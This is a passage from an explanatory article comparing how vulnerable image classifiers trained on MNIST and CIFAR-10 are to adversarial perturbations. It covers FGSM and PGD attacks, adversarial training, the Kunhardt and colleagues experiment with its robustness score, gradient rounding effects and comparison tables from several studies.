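# Does the training dataset change adversarial vulnerability? Digit images and object images under the same architectures

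## The question, the two datasets and the attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually a small change to many pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. Neural networks that classify images are generally vulnerable to such changes. Networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, usually withstand larger changes than networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of objects.

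The difference in adversarial vulnerability between digit and object classifiers could come from the images, the labels, the number of examples, or the networks, since researchers often use a different network for each dataset. The question here is how much of that difference the training data cause when the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections) stays the same.

### The two datasets

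MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database* explains that its makers, LeCun, Cortes and Burges, mixed two collections from the US standards agency NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and a messier one written by high-school students. The originals were pure black and white. The makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, which produced some grey at the edges of the strokes, and then centred it in a 28 × 28 frame. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers between 0 (background) and 255 (ink), most of them close to 0 or 255.

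Classifying these digits is easy by modern standards. A linear classifier gets 88% of the test images right. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), gets about 99%, and the best entry in the table kept by LeCun and colleagues gets 99.77%.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels in size. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes, with 6,000 images of each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, about four times as many as an MNIST image has.

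Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, took longer to rise here. The early convolutional network on Krizhevsky's page had an error rate of 18%, or 11% with artificially varied copies of the training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects reference figures for networks without any robustness training. Among these, ResNet-18 (a fairly small network with shortcut connections between layers) reaches 93.0%, the larger WideResNet-28-10 96.0%, and the best model of any kind 99.5%.

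From here on, pixel values run from 0 to 1, which means dividing the stored numbers by 255.

### Loss, gradient and the size of a change

A classifier takes an image x and outputs a probability for each class. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss over the training images.

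An attacker uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and varies the pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes every entry. An attacker who knows the weights can then work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise the loss.

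The attacker also needs a limit, or the problem becomes trivial. Write δ for the whole change to the image and δᵢ for the change to pixel value i. Two measures of its size recur in this literature:

- The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, so the L2 length can reach ε√n for an image of n values. This maximum is 8.4 for an MNIST image at ε = 0.3 and about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). L∞ budgets are only sensible up to 0.5. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than this can turn any image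 into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the original class.

### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the + or − of each entry. An example with three-pixel images shows why this works so well. Suppose a classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.9 and outputs "class A" when s is positive. The image x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) belongs to class A, and its score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the classifier labels it correctly.

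The loss rises as the score falls. The signs of the loss gradient are therefore the opposite of the signs of the weights: (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives x′ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and the new score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.9 = −0.15. The answer is now wrong. The score has dropped by 0.35, which is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This holds for any linear classifier with weights w:

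w·(x − ε sign(w)) = w·x − ε Σ|wᵢ|

No pixel changed by more than 0.1, but every change pushed the score in the same direction. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score shifts by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as the main explanation of adversarial examples, because tiny changes to hundreds or thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the score. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

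For a linear classifier, the FGSM step is the most damaging change that an L∞ budget allows. An attacker limited instead to the same L2 length, about 0.17 in the example, would do better by changing the first pixel most, because its weight is largest. For a deep network, the FGSM step only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient changes as the image does. Even so, at ε = 0.25 it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, and at ε = 0.1 it made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of the CIFAR-10 test images. These two budgets cannot be compared to measure the gap between the datasets, because Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images in a way that rescaled the pixel values.

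Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget, and may repeat the attack from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

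Neither attack is certain to find the most damaging change. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper estimate that a better attack could lower. Mądry and colleagues still had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. An isolated, much worse point could still exist, but gradient-based methods seem unlikely to find it.

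### Training against the attack

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, replaces the originals with the altered images while keeping the correct labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies taking the weight gradient at the altered image, although its assumptions do not quite hold in practice because real networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

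Adversarial training can fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the networks became resistant to FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Successful adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

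### Three questions about robustness

The question "Is MNIST more robust than CIFAR-10?" can mean at least three things. A(f, ε) denotes the share of images that a classifier f labels correctly under every possible change within the budget ε.

- **Vulnerability after ordinary training** is about A(f, ε) when f has only ever trained on unaltered images.
- **Achievable robustness** is the highest robust accuracy that any known training method reaches on the dataset.
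- **The limit for any classifier** is the highest value of A(f, ε) over all functions f, including those that nobody knows how to find. It depends only on the data distribution and the budget.

An ordinarily trained network can do very badly under attack even when training differently on the same data would make it much more accurate. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, but the same architecture kept 95.6% under the same attack after adversarial training. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on CIFAR-10 in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, where they measured how far 100 test images lie from the nearest point where a network's answer changes. They estimate that changes of L2 length 0.25 reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, but an adversarially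 trained network's only from 90.83% to 79.93%.

We can't determine the limit from achievable robustness either. If some network reaches 46%, the limit is probably at least about that high, but it could be 50% or 99%. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) distinguishes four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. Only the first, that no robust classifier exists, is about the limit. The others are that finding one takes too much data, that finding one takes too much computation, and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

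They also proved that what is achievable can fall far short of the limit. They constructed a two-class task in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. An ordinary, fragile classifier is easy to learn. But algorithms that learn through statistical averages over the data, including the standard way of training neural networks, need exponentially many queries to find a classifier that resists even small changes. The task is artificial, and the proof does not show that the same is true for photographs.

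In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, no algorithm can learn a robust classifier from too few examples, although a single example is enough for good clean accuracy. This is a limit on learning from few examples, not on classifiers themselves. A robust classifier exists in that model, and a simple averaging rule finds it with enough examples.

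### The figures that started the inquiry

Around 2018, the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues were the standard reference points for robustness on the two datasets. Their robust accuracies under L∞ budgets were as follows.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

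The MNIST network kept about 89% accuracy against attacks with a perturbation budget nearly ten times as large as the one that reduced the CIFAR-10 network to about 46%. Schmidt and colleagues got similar accuracies, about 90% and 47%, and described the CIFAR-10 result as the best published at the time. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 survey reaches 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) set out to explain the gap between the datasets, which was puzzling because the best clean accuracies on the two differed by less than three percentage points.

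These figures describe achievable robustness and do not come from a controlled comparison. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer, while the CIFAR-10 network was a much bigger residual network. This difference probably does not explain the gap, since Mądry and colleagues found that bigger networks resist attack better, which should have favoured CIFAR-10.

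The datasets also differ in at least four ways that could confound the comparison. The first is clean accuracy, because a network that already misclassifies many unaltered images starts lower before any attack. When Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained one architecture in the same way on both datasets, it reached around 99% on MNIST and around 80% on CIFAR-10. The second is input statistics, meaning properties of the images apart from their labels, such as contrast, size and how close the pixel values come to pure black and white. The third is the task, since naming a digit and naming an object may call for different features even in the same picture. The fourth is the amount of data. The training sets are similar in size, with about 6,000 images per class in MNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10, but a number that is ample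 for plain digits may be too small for photographs, especially if robustness needs more examples than clean accuracy does. Using the same architecture and training recipe for both datasets, as Kunhardt and colleagues did, doesn't control for any of these four differences.

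## The same networks trained on digits and on objects

Kunhardt and colleagues tested directly whether the dataset matters by training three architectures on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. They attacked every network with FGSM at the same perturbation budgets and compared how fast accuracy fell. In all three architectures, the fully trained digit networks were more robust. The size of the difference is less certain because the study's robustness score is unreliable for networks that fail at very small budgets, and FGSM is a weak attack.

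### The experiment

The three architectures were LeNet, ResNet50 (a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18) and a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns. The fully connected network had one hidden layer. Kunhardt and colleagues gave that layer 7,500 units so that the network's number of adjustable weights would be of the same order as ResNet50's.

To feed both datasets to identical networks, they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels and converted them to three colour channels. They left out the colour normalisation that is usual for CIFAR-10, so that both datasets kept their natural pixel values. In preliminary runs, networks trained on the enlarged digits were slightly less robust than those trained on the originals. The enlargement therefore probably reduced robustness on MNIST, although those runs also used somewhat different architectures.

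For each architecture, the same 20 sets of random starting weights were used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so neither dataset could get better starting weights by chance. All networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with the same momentum, the same weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and a batch size of 125. LeNet and the fully connected network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), and ResNet50 trained for 125. No network used adversarial training or data augmentation.

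Kunhardt and colleagues then attacked each network with FGSM at nine budgets: zero, 0.0125, 0.025, and every multiple of 0.05 up to 0.3. They compared the averages of the 20 runs using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two groups have equal variance, with a significance level of 5%.

The same settings may not suit both datasets equally well. ResNet50 reached 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is low for a network of this kind. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the dataset under one training recipe, and that change also affects clean accuracy.

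### Why clean accuracy gets in the way

Three reasonable measures of vulnerability can rank the same two networks differently. Suppose an attack lowers a digit network's accuracy from 99% to 49.5% and an object network's from 80% to 40%. The digit network is more accurate under attack, but it lost more percentage points (49.5 against 40). Each network lost half of its clean accuracy, so the relative loss is equal.

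Kunhardt and colleagues chose the relative version. Write f(ε) for the accuracy at budget ε, and ε₁ for the largest budget, here 0.3. Their normalised robustness is

R = 1 / (f(0) · ε₁) × ∫₀^ε₁ f(ε) dε

The score is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the area the network would have if the attack had no effect. A network that loses no accuracy scores 1, and one that fails at the smallest change scores close to 0.

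R is also one minus the average relative loss of accuracy. The relative change at a budget ε is (f(ε) − f(0)) / f(0), which is f(ε)/f(0) − 1. Averaging that over the range from 0 to ε₁ gives

(1/ε₁) ∫₀^ε₁ [f(ε)/f(0) − 1] dε = R − 1

An R of 0.52 therefore means that the network lost 48% of its clean accuracy on average across the range.

R can also be rescaled into an average attack budget, which makes it easier to compare with other measurements. For each image that the network classifies correctly, let d be the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, and assume it also succeeds at every larger budget. Then f(ε)/f(0) is the share of these images with d greater than ε, and the area under that curve is the average of d, with values above ε₁ counted as ε₁. So 0.3 × R is the average budget needed to fool the network on these images, with each image's budget capped at 0.3.

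Dividing by f(0) excludes only the images that the network got wrong before the attack, so it does not remove every effect of clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies a fifth of the clean images probably also gets many others right by only a narrow margin, and an attack can easily change those predictions. If low clean accuracy and narrow margins have a common cause, R still does not separate their effects.

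### The scores

These are the averages for the fully trained networks, with the standard deviation over the 20 runs in brackets.

| Architecture | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 | Average fooling budget (0.3 × R), MNIST | Average fooling budget, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 (0.011) | 0.097 (0.008) | 0.156 | 0.029 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 (0.040) | 0.139 (0.038) | 0.172 | 0.042 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 (0.001) | 0.034 (0.0003) | 0.094 | 0.010 |

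Chance variation between runs can't explain differences of this size. Even for ResNet50, where the runs vary most, the Welch statistic is about 35, and a value slightly above 2 would be significant. The test covers only variation in the starting weights and the order of training. The comparison uses just one dataset of digits and one of objects, so the significance does not extend to digits and objects in general.

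Architecture also affects the score. On MNIST, ResNet50 scores nearly twice as high as the fully connected network. But the lowest MNIST score, 0.313, is more than double the highest CIFAR-10 score, 0.139.

### During training

Kunhardt and colleagues also attacked the networks at earlier stages of training. The "Late" column refers to epoch 150 for LeNet and the fully connected network, and to epoch 100 for ResNet50.

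| Network and dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 | Late | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.438 | 0.499 | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.550 | 0.521 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| ResNet50, MNIST | 0.243 | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.487 | 0.572 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.312 | 0.313 |
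| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

The MNIST networks mostly gain robustness as they train. The CIFAR-10 networks are less robust after ten epochs than after one. The scores of LeNet and ResNet50 fall by about two thirds, and the fully connected network's score falls by about a quarter. Robustness differs significantly between the datasets at every checkpoint except ResNet50 after one epoch.

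The high early scores on CIFAR-10 may not reflect robustness. A network that gives the same answer for every image has 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes, and no attack can change that, so its R is a perfect 1. A barely trained network partly resembles one like this. If it has 30% clean accuracy and drops to 10% at the first attack, it scores 0.35, which is higher than the fully trained fully connected network's score on MNIST.

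### Pretraining on the other dataset

Kunhardt and colleagues took networks fully trained on one dataset and then trained them on the other, using the same procedure. If robustness came from general ways of processing images that a network learns early, training on digits first might make an object network more robust. The final scores were as follows.

| Architecture | MNIST only | CIFAR-10, then MNIST | CIFAR-10 only | MNIST, then CIFAR-10 |
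|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.097 | 0.109 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.139 | 0.115 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.321 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

A network's score depends almost entirely on the dataset it was trained on last. Pretraining changed the final R by at most 0.024, while the gap between the datasets was 0.28 to 0.43. Networks that finished on MNIST were more robust than those that finished on CIFAR-10 at every checkpoint and in every architecture.

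The small effects that remain have no common direction. LeNet became slightly worse on digits after training on objects, and slightly better on objects after training on digits. Kunhardt and colleagues call this visual hysteresis, by analogy with materials whose state depends on their history. The fully connected network showed the opposite effect in both cases. The drop for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 only just passes the significance test, with a Welch statistic of about 2.1. With 36 comparisons between pretrained and fresh networks, one or two would pass by chance.

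The carry-over was larger earlier in training. After one epoch on digits, the LeNet that had already learned objects scored 0.249, against 0.438 for a fresh LeNet. By the end, the difference had shrunk to 0.017. The second round of training was as long as the first and began at the same high learning rate, so it could easily have overwritten what the networks had learned. A shorter second round with a lower learning rate might have preserved more.

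### How finely R can measure

The nine budgets are spaced for networks that fail between 0.05 and 0.3. Kunhardt and colleagues estimate the area by joining the measured points with straight lines (the trapezoid method). If accuracy is already zero at the first non-zero budget, 0.0125, the estimate still includes a triangle between 0 and 0.0125, and R is 0.5 × 0.0125 / 0.3 ≈ 0.021. A network that fails at ε = 0.0001 therefore gets the same score as one that fails at ε = 0.012. The fully connected network's R on CIFAR-10 is 0.034, only slightly above this score.

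Chance accuracy adds a larger distortion. Attacked accuracy often falls below the 10% expected from guessing, because the attacker is steering the network away from the right answer. At larger budgets, FGSM can damage the image so much that the network is more or less guessing, and accuracy rises back towards 10%. This rebound, which is counted as robustness in R, appeared in some of Kunhardt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curves.

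Invented curves show how much this matters. Each network has 80% clean accuracy but no useful resistance to attacks at ε = 0.0125 or above.

| Accuracy under attack | R |
|---|---|
| 0% at every budget from 0.0125 | 0.021 |
| 0% up to 0.1, then 10% from 0.15 | 0.094 |
| 10% at every budget from 0.0125 | 0.143 |

The three CIFAR-10 scores were 0.034, 0.097 and 0.139, well within the range that networks with no resistance at the tested budgets would produce. The real networks may have had some resistance, but R isn't enough to show it. The scores also don't show that ResNet50 is four times as robust as the fully connected network on CIFAR-10.

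The MNIST scores do not have the same problem. A digit network whose accuracy fell from 99% straight to chance would score about 0.12, well below the lowest MNIST score of 0.313. R is therefore good evidence that the digit networks were more robust, but it doesn't reliably measure how many times more robust they were. The true ratio may be larger than the fourfold to ninefold difference in the table, since the distortions mostly inflate the CIFAR-10 scores.

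Using the same range of ε, from 0 to 0.3, for both datasets is part of the problem. Kunhardt and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, because attacking one dataset harder than the other would have confounded the comparison. But 87.5% of the weight in their R falls on budgets of 0.05 and above, where an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has usually failed already. The range is also a little short for some digits, because an image that would need ε = 0.4 counts as 0.3.

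### Other ways to score the same networks

Showing the raw accuracy curves avoids all of these choices, and Kunhardt and colleagues print them in an appendix. The curves show where accuracy falls and whether it rebounds, but they are less helpful when two curves start at different heights and cross.

A chance-corrected score would subtract 0.1 from f(ε), set any negative result to zero, and divide by f(0) − 0.1. All three invented networks above would then score 0.021, and a network that always guesses would no longer score 1. The coarse grid would still limit how low the score can go, though testing more budgets below 0.0125 would lower that limit. Kunhardt and colleagues note that a correction becomes essential when the datasets have different numbers of classes, since chance is 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. For that case, they suggest d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

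The median smallest perturbation needs no range. The evaluator searches for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, then takes the median. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argues for this measure because the ranking of networks can depend on the chosen budget. At a budget of ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88% accuracy and another model kept 77%. But the second model had the larger median, 0.44 against 0.34, and a budget of 0.35 would have reversed the accuracy ranking.

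The median still depends on clean accuracy because that paper counts images the network already misclassifies as zero. With 80% clean accuracy, a fifth of the images start at zero, so the overall median is the point where the attack has succeeded on only 37.5% of the correctly classified images. With 99% clean accuracy, that figure is 49.5%. Taking the median over only the correctly classified images removes this difference.

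One could also stop training on each dataset when the networks reach the same clean accuracy. This works poorly for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because a digit network probably passes 80% during its first epoch, and the comparison would be between a barely trained network and a fully trained one. The checkpoints above allow a rough version of this comparison. After one epoch, every architecture already scored higher on MNIST than it did on CIFAR-10 after full training. The two scores were closest for ResNet50, at 0.243 on MNIST and 0.139 on CIFAR-10.

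Equal clean accuracy doesn't imply equal robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) examined 9,360 small networks that an automated search had produced for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255 correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of weights. But among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack spanned 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. These networks were trained partly on attacked images, so the result applies only loosely to ordinary training.

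### Does FGSM flatter confident digit networks?

A network that is right 99% of the time is often extremely sure of its answers, and this can interfere with the attack. A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = Σ pⱼ ∇ₓ(zⱼ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes j

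where y is the correct class. If the network is nearly certain, every wrong class has a tiny pⱼ, and the whole gradient is tiny. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at unaltered images, against one half at the nearest adversarial examples.

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient is a problem only when rounding errors affect it. If the logit of the best wrong class is Δ below that of the correct class, the wrong class's probability is roughly e^(−Δ). In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 at a gap of about 17. The computed gradient can then lose the part that would lower the correct class's score, and the attack may move in a poor direction. At gaps of around 100, the remaining terms also round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM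 returns the image unchanged and the network appears perfectly robust.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained small fully connected networks with a penalty that pushed the hidden units to their extremes. FGSM reduced one network's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%, because every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images and the attack left those images unchanged. When they computed the gradient in a more stable way, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

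The ordinarily trained version of the same network had no zero entries, and plain FGSM cut its accuracy from 98% to 2.5%. Another measurement suggests that gradients usually don't round to zero in ordinary networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the sum of the absolute logits as 5.8 on average for an ordinary network. The gap between two logits can't exceed that sum, so it was typically far below 17. The same sum averaged 482 in a network trained by defensive distillation, a method that inflates the logits, and its gradients did round to zero.

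The networks of Kunhardt and colleagues may still have had the problem. They were trained for up to 300 epochs, and logits tend to keep growing once a network fits its training data, although weight decay limits the growth. An odd change in the ResNet50 results would fit such an effect. Between epochs 100 and 125, R rose from 0.487 to 0.572 on MNIST and from 0.076 to 0.139 on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.004 to 0.038. Rounding could have disabled the attack on some images in some runs. A stronger rebound towards chance could also explain the CIFAR-10 change, and FGSM scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

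An experiment by Cubuk and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They added a loss term that rewarded MNIST networks for being more confident. The networks became more resistant to attacks that used their own gradients, but not significantly more robust to adversarial images computed on other networks. Greater confidence made the gradients less useful to the attacker but did not make the networks' answers much harder to change.

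PGD doesn't automatically solve this, since it computes the gradient the same way at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace PGD's overestimates of robustness with cross-entropy loss to underflow and rounding in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, and show how the error depends on the gap between the two largest logits. They correct for this by rescaling the logits by that gap before computing the loss. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rescaled attack found more adversarial examples than attacks with the usual losses.

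### What stronger attacks find

Another weakness of FGSM on both datasets is its reliance on a single large step. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar images when the budget is small, but not when it is large. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (*DeepFool*, 2015) note that on some datasets no value of ε, however large, lets FGSM fool a network on every image.

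FGSM moderately overstates the robustness of an ordinary MNIST network. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* tested a convolutional network with 99.1% clean accuracy. The median perturbation needed to fool it was 0.10 under FGSM and 0.08 under an iterative attack equivalent to PGD. Attacks that used gradients from a substitute network, and so would have worked even if the target's own gradients had vanished, also gave 0.08. FGSM therefore overstated this network's robustness by about a quarter. At ε = 0.3, the network kept 4% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under the iterative attack.

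Joining these FGSM figures (99% at ε = 0, 50% at 0.10 and 4% at 0.3) with straight lines gives an R of roughly 0.43. The LeNet and ResNet50 of Kunhardt and colleagues scored somewhat higher on MNIST, at 0.52 and 0.57. The difference could come from the training recipe or from a weaker attack on very confident networks.

FGSM can overstate the robustness of object networks at least as much as that of digit networks. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.1% clean accuracy scored 55.2% after one FGSM step of 4/255, but only 2.6% after 12 PGD steps of 1/255 each. An ordinary MNIST network in the same paper fell from 99.4% to 9.2% under FGSM at ε = 0.2 and to 0% under PGD. So there is little reason to think that replacing FGSM with PGD would lower only the MNIST scores.

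Using PGD instead of FGSM could well change the ranking of architectures. Mądry and colleagues found that making ordinarily trained networks larger improved their resistance to one-step attacks, but in the same experiments PGD reduced accuracy to zero at every size, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. ResNet50's lead over the fully connected network may therefore be partly an effect of FGSM. A single large budget is also useless for comparing ordinary networks across datasets, because differences in vulnerability can't be measured once every network's accuracy is zero.

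### Other measurements with similar architectures

Measuring the smallest successful change avoids this floor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to do this. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, takes that step, and repeats until the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier with score s and weights w, the smallest L∞ change is |s| / Σ|wᵢ|. The three-pixel example in the previous section had a score of 0.2 and absolute weights that sum to 3.5, so a change just above 0.057 is enough. The FGSM step of 0.1 was nearly twice the size needed.

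"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" tested similar LeNets on the two datasets, with two layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. The smallest L∞ change that altered the network's classification averaged 0.10 of the image's largest pixel value for MNIST and 0.015 for CIFAR-10. Measured in L2, the averages were 0.20 and 0.030 of the image's L2 norm. By both measures, the MNIST network required a change nearly seven times as large.

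*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also used nearly matching architectures for the two datasets. Both networks had the same sequence of layers, but the CIFAR-10 network had twice as many convolutional filters and slightly wider fully connected layers. Clean accuracy was 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. Each attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, and the figures below are for the wrong class that was easiest to reach. The paper's own attack uses the logits instead of the softmax probabilities, which protects it from the vanishing gradients described above.

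| L∞ measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunhardt and colleagues, LeNet: average FGSM budget, capped at 0.3 | 0.156 | 0.029 | 5 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, LeNet: FGSM budget that fools 90% of images | 0.26 | 0.028 | 9 |
| Same networks: DeepFool average | 0.10 | 0.015 | 7 |
| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*: FGSM average | 0.22 | 0.015 | 15 |
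| Same networks: iterative gradient sign average | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 18 |
| Same networks: attack on the logits, average | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 14 |

The rows measure slightly different things, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. But the gap doesn't disappear with better attacks. For the LeNets of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the ratio falls a little, from nine to seven, and part of that drop may come from comparing a 90% threshold with an average. For the other pair, the ratio stays at around fifteen, even under the attack that vanishing gradients should not affect. If FGSM had produced the MNIST advantage by failing on confident digit networks, the ratio under that attack should have been much closer to one.

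Differences in clean accuracy may account for some of the gap between digit and object classifiers, but probably not for most of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a second CIFAR-10 architecture, Network in Network, which had 88.5% clean accuracy against 77.4% for LeNet. The average smallest change that fooled it was 0.008, about half of LeNet's 0.015, so higher accuracy did not bring the object classifier closer to the digit classifiers. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Paiton and colleagues, mentioned earlier, was also very accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness to an L2 change of 0.25. An average L2 change of 0.17 was enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network in the table, compared with 1.36 for its MNIST counterpart.

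The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures from Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, are not a usable comparison. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 65.9% on MNIST and from 78.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10. The gap between the datasets looks much smaller here, but the CIFAR-10 images were standardised, which rescales the pixels, and the MNIST images were not, so ε = 0.1 meant different changes in the two cases. The MNIST network was also less accurate than a simple linear classifier.

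### The same power law on every dataset

Cubuk and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all of this. They defined adversarial error as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and found that for small budgets it follows

adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B

with B between about 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM and PGD. This held for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and for linear classifiers, fully connected networks and deep convolutional ones. It even held for a network that had memorised MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, where B was 1.2. They called the behaviour universal and argued that it does not come from the specific content of the datasets.

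Cubuk and colleagues start their explanation from the gap Δ between the two largest logits. A small attack closes this gap at a roughly constant rate g, so it succeeds on an image when Δ < gε. If the density of gaps near zero is a constant C, the share of images with a gap below gε is about Cgε. The error then grows in proportion to ε, so B is close to 1. They found this pattern in the gaps of trained networks and also among logits drawn at random.

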